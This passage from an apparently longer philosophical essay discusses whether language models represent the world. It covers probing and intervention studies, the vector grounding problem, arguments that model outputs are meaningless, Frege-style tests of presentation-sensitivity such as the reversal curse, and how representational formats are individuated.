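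Carrying information about something is not enough to represent it. A written list of the moves in an Othello game carries full information about the board, since anyone who knows the rules can replay the game. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that Othello-GPT's vectors might merely preserve the moves, while the probe learned the rules and computed the board from them. Restricting the probe to weighted sums of the numbers in the vectors limits its ability to do this. But even a simple probe could detect information in the vectors that the model never uses.

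An intervention tests whether the model uses the information a probe finds. The researchers altered the vectors so that the probe classified a black square as white, and the model then predicted moves that suited the altered board. This is much better evidence that the model represents the board than the probe's success alone, though Goldstein and Levinstein note that some of the model's success may also come from a collection of rules of thumb. Interventions still need probes, because changing a vector shows its effects but not what normally causes it.

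Yetman combines the two kinds of evidence. A state R of a system represents z if

1. R carries information about z,
2. the system can exploit that information,
3. exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z, and
4. R plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

A map of Toronto carries information about which ink the printers had, but a visitor who uses it to find her way does nothing that concerns ink, so the map doesn't represent the ink. If she could use the map only to mop up spilled milk, she couldn't exploit what it shows about the streets. Yetman doesn't require that she use the map successfully, since someone who always holds it upside down will keep getting lost but still has a map.

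These conditions rule out a mere correlation. Yetman offers them as sufficient, not as a definition, and leaves open whether language models represent the world or only text.

### How could a vector be about Poland?

Othello-GPT can work out the state of the board from the moves because the moves determine it, but nothing in the phrase "the capital of Poland" determines which city that is, and a model trained only on text has had no contact with Poland. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how such a model's vectors could have any meaning beyond what human readers give them. Their problem builds on one that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990, when he imagined trying to learn Chinese with only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every word leads only to more Chinese words. A language model's vectors are less arbitrary than the shapes of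 words, since tokens that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, but this still only relates tokens to other tokens.

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that "grounding" can mean. A representation might be linked to the senses and movement, to other words, to speakers' shared practices, to a body of knowledge, or to the things it stands for. They think the grounding problem concerns only the last of these, which they call referential grounding. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

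On causal-informational accounts, a state is about whatever reliably causes it or varies with it. A text-only model could have such a link to coconuts through the people who wrote its training text, because coconuts lead people to write "coconut". But people also write about absent and imaginary coconuts, so the link is loose. On teleological accounts, a state is about whatever evolution or learning selected it to carry information about.

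Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a state has referential grounding if it stands in the right causal-informational relations to the world and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information. They think that fine-tuning with human feedback helps some models meet this standard. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), they also allow that models can meet it in limited domains without such feedback. A model doesn't need a camera or a body to meet it, and having them isn't enough, since learning which captions go with which images could just be learning more statistical patterns. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe in a later blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, that models now more often handle images and work within systems that use tools.

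On structural-correspondence accounts, a network's state represents part of the world at least partly because relations among the network's states mirror relations among things in the world. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses a study in which Mostafa Abdou and colleagues examined three models trained on text. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar vectors, so the arrangement of the vectors matched the arrangement of the colours to a modest but significant degree.

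Williams thinks a match like this is not enough, because matches are too easy to find. Distances between states of a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. The system must also exploit the match, which means that its processing depends on the relation between the states and its success depends on how closely that relation fits the world.

Some evidence suggests that processing depends on such relations. Jack Merullo and colleagues gave models one example, that the capital of France is Paris, and asked for the capital of Poland. At certain layers, the models added a vector that changed the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while a model was processing "China", the model moved towards "Beijing", and when it was processing "Somalia", it moved towards "Mogadishu". The addition had no effect in 37% of cases.

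### Facts about Poland or facts about text?

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) imagine an octopus that taps an underwater telegraph cable between two islands. It learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. When the islander mentions coconuts, the octopus can send a sensible reply, but it has no way to connect the signal with coconuts. Bender and Koller think text-only models are in the same position.

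A sceptic can doubt that structural correspondence provides the missing connection, because the statistics of text could produce the correspondence on their own. Colours that look alike turn up in similar sentences, so the statistics of colour words mirror the similarities between the colours. A model that exploited only those statistics would end up with vectors that mirror the similarities too. The same could be true of countries and capitals.

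Williams chooses between these explanations by asking what the model's task is. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. Williams decides which task a model has by looking at how it was trained. Pre-training adjusts the weights only according to which token came next, so it selects for likely text. Fine-tuning on human preferences can select for correct answers, because raters prefer some answers to others based on what they mean.

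However, raters can reward only what they believe. A rater who hasn't heard about Kraków will rate "Warsaw" highly, which suggests that fine-tuning selects for agreement with raters. A defender can reply that raters usually believe Warsaw is the capital because it is, so the fact helps explain the high rating. This reply seems right for simple geography, but less so for questions that raters often get wrong.

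Pre-training might also produce states that are about the world, because such states help the model predict text. For example, a model imitating someone who is bad at geography might start from the true capital and then adjust its answer. Williams proposes a test in which researchers could shift the vectors to match either the real pairs of countries and capitals or the pairs that occur together most often in text. These will sometimes differ, since "Australia" probably appears with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". If matching the real pairs improves performance more, the model is exploiting the facts about capitals.

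Yida Chen and colleagues used probes to find the directions that tracked latitude and longitude in two models, then pushed the vectors for cities away from the correct coordinates. The models became much worse at identifying which country a city was in. But the researchers didn't compare this effect with the effect of disturbing the match to word statistics. They also scored the answers for truth, although neither model had received human feedback, so by Williams's standard they should have scored them for probability. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that text-only models represent geography itself.

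### Are the outputs meaningless?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give a short argument:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has the right kind of intentions.
2. Language models don't have intentions of that kind.
3. So their outputs have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is a speaker, Sita, who says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would say that she has said something false, so what she meant by "bat" must help to determine what she said. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, because any string of sounds could have belonged to many languages. "There is something in the boot" means one thing in British English and another in Canadian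 English, and the speaker's intention determines which she is speaking. On their view, it is enough that Sita's concept of the flying animal leads her to say "bat". She doesn't have to think about any of this.

They argue that models lack even these implicit intentions, partly because "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about, so the vector can't settle what the word means. This is true only of the vector a token starts with. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, attention changes a token's vector to reflect the words before it. In later layers, the vector for "bat" can differ depending on whether the text has mentioned caves or cricket.

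Hattiangadi and Schoubye's point about training is stronger. They think that throughout training, models learn to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs the models have are about correlations between tokens. They treat fine-tuning as more training in token prediction, but Williams denies that it is.

Another reply, from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, is that models can borrow the meanings of words from the people who wrote the training data. Suppose Lucy has never heard of Peano and reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, but when Lucy repeats the claim, she is still talking about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with Kripke's point that to borrow a name, you must intend to use it as others do. If you hear "Napoleon" and give the name to your pet aardvark, you aren't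 talking about the emperor. Borrowing also doesn't settle which kind of bat an ambiguous sentence is about.

Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't show that a network's internal states lack content. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain the meaning of Sita's words by the concept that caused them, and that concept must already be about animals. It can't get its content from a further intention of the same kind, because that intention would need content too. So mental content must have some other source, which might also give content to an activation vector. Their remaining objection is that a model's states concern only tokens, but that is still a claim about what the states are about.

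### Chalmers's thought log

Chalmers wants researchers to interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing or desiring that something is the case. He calls this propositional interpretability. It requires more than knowing which concepts are active, because *kill* and *humans* could both be active in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". It also requires knowing the system's attitude to the proposition, because a system that believes an earthquake has happened is very different from one whose goal is to cause it. Chalmers's long-term aim is a thought log, a running record of a system's attitudes, such as the goal of winning a chess game or a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win it.

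Chalmers introduces generalized propositional attitudes to avoid debates about whether AI systems have minds. A thermostat has no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense, but it can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal that it be 70. He also counts states whose content doesn't fit a proposition built like a sentence, such as a mouse's map-like representation of places. The map represents the world as being a certain way, which may be right or wrong, and we can specify its content as a set of possible worlds or perhaps as a spatial structure.

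How we specify content affects whether it depends on format. If we specify contents as sets of possible worlds, the map of the three buildings and the equivalent list of coordinates have the same content. If we instead specify the map's content as a spatial structure and the list's content as a set of sentence-like propositions, their contents differ. But this difference comes from how we chose to specify the contents, so it isn't evidence that the formats made the difference.

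Chalmers doesn't say how finely a thought log should divide contents, though several of his remarks bear on it. "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is strong" would share one entry if contents are sets of possible worlds, but would have separate entries if contents are propositions composed of concepts and the system has two concepts of the man. He also distinguishes wide content, which depends on a system's environment, from narrow content, which depends only on its internal states. He thinks that for many purposes an interpreter can replace "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here". Similar descriptions, such as "the man in the cape" and "the man in the office", would distinguish thoughts about Superman from thoughts about Clark Kent.

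The methods that would produce the log also affect how finely it divides contents. Researchers train a propositional probe on examples labelled true or false. "Superman is in the room" and "Clark Kent is in the room" would get the same label every time, so a probe can't learn from the labels to tell them apart. Jiahai Feng and colleagues (2024) use a method that picks out names and countries and then checks which ones the model has bound together, giving results such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). This method would probably list Superman and Clark separately, but only because the text used two names. Neither result would show whether the model treats them as one man.

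If no state of a network has content, then the claim that the network's contents depend on their format can only describe how people talk about it. A less drastic view is that the network's states have content but are only about tokens. These states could still differ in format, and we could ask whether their format affects their content. But "Superman" and "Clark Kent" are different tokens, so states about those tokens would not be two presentations of one man. A model can have two presentations of him only if some of its states are about the man himself.

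## Do language models keep apart two presentations of the same thing?

Someone writing a Superman story knows that Clark Kent is Superman but has to remember that Lois doesn't. A language model could be in the writer's position, in Lois's, or in neither. A model in the writer's position handles reports of other people's beliefs correctly. If the model is in Lois's position, its own states are presentation-sensitive, and it may store information about "Superman" separately from information about "Clark Kent".

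Evidence that a system is sensitive to how an object is presented is not evidence that it understands belief reports, or vice versa. Joe the dog is sensitive to how Victor appears, and may growl at him when he wears a motorcycle helmet, but Joe understands no belief reports. A well-informed model might be able to explain Lois's mistake but unable to make it.

### An early test of opacity

Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tested whether the models of a few years earlier had learned that some contexts are opaque. They started from a property of whole languages. A language is strongly transparent if each of its expressions has the same meaning wherever it can meaningfully occur. In symbols, for every expression e and every context κ,

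- ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e⟧, or
- e has no meaning in κ.

⟦e | κ⟧ is the meaning of e in the context κ, and ⟦e⟧ is its meaning on its own. The usual notation for "and", "or" and "not" is strongly transparent, because "(true and false)" is false whatever formula surrounds it.

Wu and colleagues prove that a language with opaque contexts can't be strongly transparent. The proof assumes that the meaning of a sentence depends only on the meanings its parts have there. Applied to Lois, it runs:

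1. Standing alone, "Superman" and "Clark Kent" have the same meaning.
2. Suppose English is strongly transparent. Then both names keep that meaning inside "Lois believes ... is a hero", and the surrounding words keep theirs.
3. So the two completed sentences have the same meaning.
4. But the sentences have different truth conditions, since Lois may believe one thing and not the other.
5. So English is not strongly transparent.

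Frege could accept the conclusion, because he held that names change their reference inside belief reports. Salmon would reject step 4, so the proof relies on a judgement that some philosophers dispute.

Strong transparency matters because it makes a language easier to learn from text. Merrill and others had already proved that a learner who can ask whether two expressions mean the same in a given context can, in principle, learn which expressions are equivalent in any strongly transparent language. Wu and colleagues trained a small transformer on pairs of equivalent logical formulas. A probe on its vectors was 98.8% accurate at detecting whether two new formulas had the same truth value. When they changed the language so that some negations also reversed symbols elsewhere in the formula, accuracy fell to 79.9%.

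For English, they wrote pairs of sentences that differ only in how they pick something out:

- "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space"
- "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos"

The Lao sentences count as equivalent, but the Gagarin sentences don't, because she might be a neighbour who would like to have him to dinner without knowing that he has been to space.

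Wu and colleagues tested GPT-2-XL (2019) and BERT-large (2018). They kept only identities that the model could already complete, for example by following "The official language of Laos is known as" with "Lao". They then trained a probe to tell whether two sentences were equivalent from the model's vectors for them. On simple sentences like those above, the probe was right 100% of the time for both models.

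That score is weak evidence about opacity, because every non-equivalent pair contained a verb such as "wants" and no equivalent pair did, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting those verbs. Wu and colleagues therefore joined the two kinds of clause in every sentence, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", and changed only one of the two phrases. Replacing "Lao" with "the official language of Laos" gives an equivalent pair, while replacing "Yuri Gagarin" with "the first person in space" gives a non-equivalent one. Since both verbs are always present, the probe has to separate the pairs by which verb the changed phrase belongs to.

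Accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2-XL and 51.0% for BERT-large, where guessing would give 50%. The GPT-2 probe got 85.3% of the equivalent pairs right but only 15.5% of the others, so it labelled most pairs equivalent whether or not they were. A more powerful probe might have done better. Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on these sentences. Ten thousand examples made no difference, but with enough examples both models came close to 100% accuracy, though they may have relied on a subtler shortcut.

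### Not every "wants" is opaque

The labels in this experiment depend only on the verb, so any change after "wants" makes a pair non-equivalent, whatever "she" knows. But if she is a historian of spaceflight, she knows that Gagarin was the first person in space, and it would be odd to say that she wants to meet one but not the other. Even the flat-earther wants to meet the first person in space on the *de re* reading, since there is such a man and she wants to meet him. Wu and colleagues concede that people without training would probably call the opaque pairs equivalent too.

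A model that passed would therefore have learned which verbs *can* block substitution. To determine whether a verb does so in a particular case, the model would also have to track what the person knows.

The choice of verbs and phrases further limits what the result shows. The paper introduces opacity with an example about what Lois believes, but the opaque verbs in its data are "wants", "intends", "hopes", "begs", "preferred", "suggested" and "dislikes". Each pair consists of a name and a description, partly because pairs of co-referring names are hard to collect. A name and a description usually differ in intension, since someone other than Gagarin could have been the first person in space. A model could therefore pass the test without drawing any hyperintensional distinction, the kind needed to separate Lois's two names for the same man. The identities that remained after checking what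 the models knew were all about languages, religions and capital cities, so the Gagarin pair illustrates the design but isn't typical of the data.

A better test would use stories instead of isolated sentences. The character would know in only half of the stories that two invented names belong to one person. The model would have to allow one name to be swapped for the other when she knows this and refuse the swap when she doesn't, with the same verb in both cases. Nobody seems to have published such a test, or a repeat of the 2022 experiment, on models from 2025 and 2026. We can infer almost nothing from the result for GPT-2 and BERT about models that are many times larger and trained to answer questions.

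### Belief reports in newer models

Recent work on belief reports has mostly tested whether models can separate what someone believes from what is true. In *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models. Their benchmark, KaBLE, contains 13,000 questions across 13 tasks (Stanford, 2025). In one task, the model is given a statement of the form "I believe that X" and asked "Do I believe that X?", to which the right answer is always yes.

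GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about what the user believes dropped from 98.2% when the belief was true to 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped from over 90% to 14.4%. Models did much better when the false belief belonged to a third person. Newer models were right about other people's false beliefs 95% of the time, but about the user's only 62.6% of the time.

Models that can report James's false belief but not the user's probably have the concept of a false belief. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) attributes their failure to task confusion, meaning that they answer whether X is true when they should answer whether the user believes it.

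Nguyen and Salim tested ten open-weight models on 1,000 statements, half of them false, and replaced "I believe" with 18 different expressions. On average, models were 28 percentage points less accurate on false statements than on true ones with "believe", and 50 points less accurate with "vaguely remember". With "seriously doubt", they were 14 points more accurate on false statements. Models got 25.1% of the false statements right when they checked the facts in their written reasoning, and 75.8% when they didn't.

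That comparison can't show that fact-checking causes the errors, because a difficult statement might produce both the fact-checking and the errors. So Nguyen and Salim also changed the instructions. For expressions like "I believe" and "I think", accuracy on false statements was 48.3% with the ordinary prompt. It rose to 80.7% when the prompt forbade fact-checking and fell to 37.2% when it required fact-checking. This is good evidence that much of the weakness comes from misreading the question. Nguyen and Salim did not test the strongest closed models, which may behave differently.

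In Chisholm's terms, these tests concern the truth mark. "I believe that X" leaves open whether X is true, and a model that answers by checking X ignores this. The tests don't cover the substitution mark. KaBLE never swaps one name for another, so a model could answer all its questions correctly and still accept that Lois believes Clark Kent can fly.

A substitution test on a new model would have to avoid the standard examples. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) faced the same difficulty in *Assertion and Belief* with another puzzle about belief, Moore's paradox. A person can't sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though it may well be true of them. Zheng and colleagues gave 12 models sentences of this kind about 200 different matters. Nearly all of the models ranked them as people do, below ordinary sentences and above outright contradictions, and rewording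 the sentences didn't change this result. Models with reasoning switched on accepted such a sentence 53 percentage points more often when the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet.

Another result from Zheng and colleagues makes these answers look less like an understanding of what speakers believe. They asked each model what Robin would say in a given situation and, separately, which situations she might be in if she uttered the paradoxical sentence. When Robin had evidence of rain but firmly believed it was dry, the models answered that she would say "It isn't raining". Yet they also counted this as a situation she might be in if she uttered the paradox. A listener who worked backwards from what Robin would say should have ruled it out.

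The models' written reasoning suggests that they were recalling a rule about Moore's paradox. Models in the Qwen family and Claude Haiku named Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning traces. Lois Lane is at least as familiar from philosophy textbooks, so a model could answer correctly about her from memory. Invented names would make this less likely, but the Moore results show that models can still apply a recalled rule when the wording changes. The test would also have to check whether the model's predictions of what a character will do fit its reports of what she believes.

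### Knowing a fact one way round

We need some reason to think that a model has states that work like beliefs before we can ask whether the model itself is sensitive to presentation. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that highly capable models behave coherently enough that we can predict what they do by attributing beliefs to them, at least in single decisions. Attributing beliefs was less useful for early models. The paper leaves open whether highly capable models really have beliefs, but prediction is enough here, because the case for attributing two presentations to Ralph also began with what he did.

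The reversal curse is the best-known candidate for something similar in models. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on sentences about invented people, for instance that Daphne Barrington is the director of a film called "A Journey Through Time". After training on sentences that gave the description first, a version of GPT-3 supplied the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name only about 0.1% of the time. They found the same kind of gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity in only 33%. For example, it might correctly name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but fail to name her son when asked who he is.

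The model can retrieve information about a woman under the description "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" but not under the name "Daphne Barrington". This looks like a Frege case, except that the model's training sentence stated the identity outright, whereas Lois goes wrong because nobody has told her that Superman is Clark Kent. A person who accepts that Daphne is the director doesn't need a further discovery to learn that the director is Daphne.

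Models can usually infer "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt, so they don't lack the logic. The difficulty lies in how training stores facts in the weights. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Olga Golovneva and colleagues (2024) trained models on text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact in the reversed copy. These models did far better on reversed questions. If changing the word order during training helps this much, the reversal curse is weak evidence that models think of one woman in two ways.

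Boshi Wang and Huan Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, give an explanation that comes closer to positing two mental symbols. They argue that a transformer represents a concept inconsistently, depending on whether the concept is the subject of the input or the item to be predicted, so what it learns about the director in one position doesn't carry over to the other. In Fodor's terms, the model might have two symbols for Daphne that don't match. But the split would depend on grammatical role, so it would affect everyone in the text in the same way and would have nothing to do with how Daphne in particular is presented.

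### Descriptions, languages and pictures

A model can also recall a fact about a person when a question names them but fail when it only describes them. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, trained models on pairs of invented facts in separate documents. One fact might be who Ann's husband is, and the other where he was born. The models could answer a question about either fact alone, but when asked where Ann's husband was born and required to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. They succeeded when they could write out their reasoning first, presumably because they wrote down his name and could then use it.

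Lois Lane can't work out that Clark Kent is Superman just by thinking longer. The case of Ann's husband is more like one in which the information linking two descriptions of the same person is stored, but there is no time to look it up.

Kripke's Pierre also has a counterpart in language models. Tushar Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, compiled 10,000 facts about countries and tested models on them in 13 languages. A model might correctly answer in Arabic that the artist Rashed Al Shashai comes from Saudi Arabia, but fail to do so in English or Swahili. His Arabic and English names refer to one man, as "Londres" and "London" refer to one city. But the rest of the question also changes language, so the failure could come from the words for "comes from" or from how the model produces English answers.

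Replacing a name with a picture is a more radical change of presentation. In *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, Ido Cohen and colleagues (2024) asked models factual questions about famous people and places, either naming the subject in text or showing it in an image. Accuracy was lower with images, by as much as 18% for some models. The models may have failed to recognise the faces, so the researchers built a dataset that separates recognising something from answering a question about it.

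They suggest a mechanical cause for what remains. A model seems to look up facts about a named person in fairly early layers. Information from an image reaches the words of the question only in much deeper layers, which leaves few layers for looking up facts. If so, the model has one body of information about the person, which it can reach from a name or an image, but it reaches it later from an image.

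### Which object is where?

All of these studies rely on wrong answers as evidence, and these can have many causes. Examining a model's internal states while it answers correctly avoids this problem. Some researchers have looked for vectors that represent who or what a text is about.

Denis Paperno, a computational linguist at Utrecht University, describes one example in the slides for a workshop talk. Given the sentence "Alice is in Paris, Bob is in Tokyo", a model seems to attach one code to both "Alice" and "Paris" and a different code to both "Bob" and "Tokyo". Feng and Steinhardt (2024) call these codes binding IDs. When researchers swap them, the model treats Alice as being in Tokyo. A binding ID is neither a word nor a position in the sentence. *Frege in the (Residual) Stream* (Paperno 2026) compares it to a file card on which a listener keeps notes about someone, which makes it a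 possible vehicle for Recanati's mental files.

But Alice and Bob are two people. A test for modes of presentation would need a sentence that uses two names for one person, such as "Superman is in the air, Clark Kent is at his desk". We could then check whether the model gives the names one code or two, and what happens to the codes when a later sentence states that both names refer to the same man.

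*Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) examines how models that take both images and text keep track of objects in a scene. A typical scene contains a red circle and a blue square, and the question is "Is the red circle to the left or right of the blue square?" The researchers can reverse the correct answer either by swapping the objects' positions in the scene or by swapping their roles in the question, asking where the blue square is relative to the red circle.

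Models often fail these paired tests even when they get single questions right. On photographs, one version of LLaVA answered 88.85% of single questions correctly, but it got both answers right in only 78.31% of pairs when the objects changed places and 81.03% when the roles reversed. Two text-only models scored 50% on single questions by nearly always answering "left" or "above", and never got both answers in a pair right.

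Song and colleagues then looked for a code for position. They took a model's vector at the words "red circle" in the question and subtracted the average of its vectors for all red circles. This removes what stays the same across scenes and leaves what changes. They averaged the remainders for all objects on the left to get a code for "left", and did the same for the other positions.

They edited these codes to test whether the models use them. They kept the image and the question the same but swapped the position codes in the vectors for the two objects. The table shows how often the model's answer flipped at the layer where the edit worked best.

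| What the model received | LLaVA | InternVL | Pixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image | 75.0% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| A description of the same scene | 53.6% | 87.0% | 82.3% |
| The description, given to the model's language component alone | 47.4% | 65.1% | 46.4% |

Random edits of the same size had much weaker effects. So the models use information about where each object is, and this information is found at the words that name the object, even though neither the question nor the answer includes either object's individual location.

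An object's role in the question has its own direction in the model's vector space. Song and colleagues compared the vector for the red circle when the question asked where the circle was with its vector when the circle served as the landmark. The difference pointed in much the same direction whichever object they used and whichever one the question mentioned first. Shifting the vectors against this direction weakened the model's preference for the right answer. Shifting them along it made answers about photographs more consistent when the objects swapped roles, in all nine combinations of model and input. For Pixtral with text descriptions, consistency rose from 57.8% to 65.7%.

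### Has anyone found sense and reference?

Paperno interprets these results using Frege's distinction between sense and reference. The position code behaves like a property of the referent, because it changes when the objects move but not when the question reverses their roles. The role direction changes when the question describes the scene differently but not when the objects move, so it behaves like a component of the sense. Since researchers can read and edit the two separately, Paperno concludes that Frege's distinction has passed an experimental test.

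Paperno lists several limits. The study covers only left, right, above and below, without depth or viewpoint. The text versions turn a layout into words, so they test whether a model uses a verbal description in the same way as a picture. The three models are open and have 7 to 12 billion parameters, so others may work differently. Paperno also leaves open whether a model composing a description selects the object before selecting how to describe it.

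Apart from these limits on how far the findings extend, the interpretation itself has a problem, because reversing the roles doesn't present the circle in a new way. The question calls it "the red circle" both times. Swapping co-referring terms with different senses doesn't change whether an ordinary statement is true. If Hesperus is to the left of the moon, so is Phosphorus. But reversing the roles changes the correct answer every time, because it produces a different question about the same two objects. Similarly, "Lois admires Superman" and "Superman admires Lois" give Superman different roles but don't present him in two ways. The role direction may well be part of how the model represents the question, and so part of what Frege would call the sense of the whole sentence, but it isn't a way of thinking of the circle.

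The position code also falls short of representing a referent. A representation of the circle itself would stay with the circle as it moved, but when the circle and the square change places, they exchange position codes. The code encodes a fact about an object, which is consistent with Paperno's word "property".

Paperno next proposes an experiment that is closer to what Frege had in mind, because the object stays fixed while the way of picking it out varies. A model has to complete "The blue square is to the right of", where the target is always the same red circle in the same place and only a third object changes. If the third object is a triangle, "the circle" is enough to pick out the target, but if it is another circle, the model has to produce "the red circle". If some vectors tracked the object and others changed with the description it needed, the labels "reference" and "sense" would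 fit much better.

### Missing knowledge, poor retrieval or two ways of thinking?

If a model answers a question about Daphne Barrington correctly under one name but wrongly under another, it may never have learned that both names refer to the same person, or it may have learned this and failed to use it. We can often tell which by asking it directly whether they do. If it answers yes but its other answers still depend on the name, the fault is probably in retrieval. Retrieval failure also seems to explain the case of Ann's husband and most of the loss with pictures.

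Missing knowledge is less clearly an alternative to modes of presentation, because Lois has two ways of thinking of the man and also doesn't know that he is one man, whereas Oedipus may just have lacked a fact about Jocasta. Finding that a model doesn't know that two names refer to the same thing therefore doesn't settle whether it has two ways of thinking of that thing. Lois is different because each of her names for the man gives her access to an organised body of information. She can learn something new about Clark at the office, combine it with other things she knows about Clark, and act on the result without changing what she thinks about Superman.

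A researcher could look for this pattern by training a model on invented documents. Some would describe a violinist called Marta Quill, and others a chess referee called M. J. Teller. The two are the same woman, but no document would mention this. Together, the following results would support the view that the model has two modes of presentation for her.

- New facts spread within each name but not between them. If the model learns that Quill has moved to Oslo, it should also infer that her next rehearsal is in Oslo, but should make no inferences about where Teller lives.
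- The gap between the names is much larger than the gap between two ways of wording a question about Quill. Otherwise the model may just be sensitive to wording.
- One added sentence, "Quill is Teller", makes the facts under both names available together. If the model accepts the sentence but still can't combine the facts, even with time to reason, retrieval is the better explanation.
- Editing the model's internal state for Quill changes its answers about her and leaves those about Teller alone, until it learns the identity.

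The last result would matter most, because it would locate two states that play separate roles. It would also make concrete a proposal in *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science* (2024), which describes Pierre's case in terms of belief tokens, the particular beliefs he has stored, instead of types of belief. We then don't need to decide which token is what he *really* believes about the city. We can inspect a network's states and change them one at a time, which we can't do with Pierre's.

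None of the studies so far has produced this combination of results. They show that models often fail to use information they have about a thing when the wording, language or medium changes, and that some models track separate objects separately. No study has yet tested whether a model keeps two separately usable representations of one object, as Lois does.

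## Can AI representations be told apart by their format?

A model that accepts both text and pictures turns a sentence and a photograph into lists of numbers. It is tempting to conclude that everything inside the model has one format, the vector, so there are no formats to tell apart. ("Format" still means vehicle format here.)

### Why "it is all vectors" doesn't settle the format

A laptop stores street maps, letters and songs as voltages in two ranges, but a route planner can do things with the map that it can't do with the song. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani define formats by the operations that a system can carry out on its vehicles, whether those are voltages, firing rates or the beads of an abacus. They apply the same standard to brains and artificial networks.

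Two of the properties they use are density and repleteness. A set of vehicles is dense if there is always another vehicle between any two. A vehicle is more replete if it can vary in more dimensions that matter to the computation. They illustrate this with a model of human memory built from artificial neural networks. The model compresses a detailed scene into a gist, which has fewer possible values and fewer dimensions, and later expands the gist by filling in the lost details. On their account, the format changes both times, even though the model uses vectors throughout.

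Mallory makes a related distinction between how many dimensions of variation a medium allows and how many of them the system's operations use. Suppose an activation vector contains 4,000 numbers, but later layers respond only to how far it extends in one direction. The medium has 4,000 dimensions, but the format has one. Doubling the number of entries in the vector would change the medium but not the format.

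The operations also determine whether relations between vectors matter. In a transformer, attention compares two tokens' vectors with a dot product, which multiplies them number by number and adds up the results. The dot product of (1, 2) and (3, 1) is 3 + 2 = 5. A recurrent network, an older kind, reads a text one token at a time, updating a single vector that summarizes what it has read. According to Mallory, it has no operation that compares one token's vector with another's. So even if the two networks had identical vectors for "cat" and "dog", only the transformer could use the distance between them.

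Some of the vehicles that Mallory finds in a transformer are purely nominal. The model's vocabulary might number "cat" 17 and "dog" 4,021, and nothing about cats or dogs corresponds to the gap between the numbers. Other vehicles are analogue, because their arrangement matches one in the world. Analogue vehicles are structural representations only if the model also uses the relations between them to compute relations between the things they represent.

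Maley would count a representation as structural if and only if it is analogue. Mallory now accepts Maley's looser, many-to-one kind of match, but still insists that a match is structural representation only if some operation uses it. In *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, Shea distinguishes another property, organization. Representations are organized when similar vehicles carry similar contents, as when similar firing rates stand for similar numbers of items.

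Klein (2025) also looks at operations but finds less variety. *What do Language Models Model?* argues from general features of the transformer architecture that it supports at best a linear format for processing, whereas human language relies on "supralinear" formats. Klein takes this as a reason to treat language models as models of the texts they learned from, not of human abilities. Klein and Mallory could both be right, because Klein classifies the architecture as a whole and Mallory classifies the vehicles inside it.

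### Seven codes or a circle

Suppose one network represents the days of the week with seven separate codes. Monday is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), Tuesday is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and so on. Another represents them as points on a circle of radius 1, in calendar order, spaced 360/7 (about 51.4) degrees apart. Both networks have a vector for each day, but the distances between the vectors differ from one network to the other.

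| Days apart | Distance between separate codes | Distance between points on the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 1.95 |

On the circle, a small error in Monday's vector is more likely to turn it into Sunday or Tuesday than into Thursday. With separate codes, the same error is equally likely to produce any of the wrong days.

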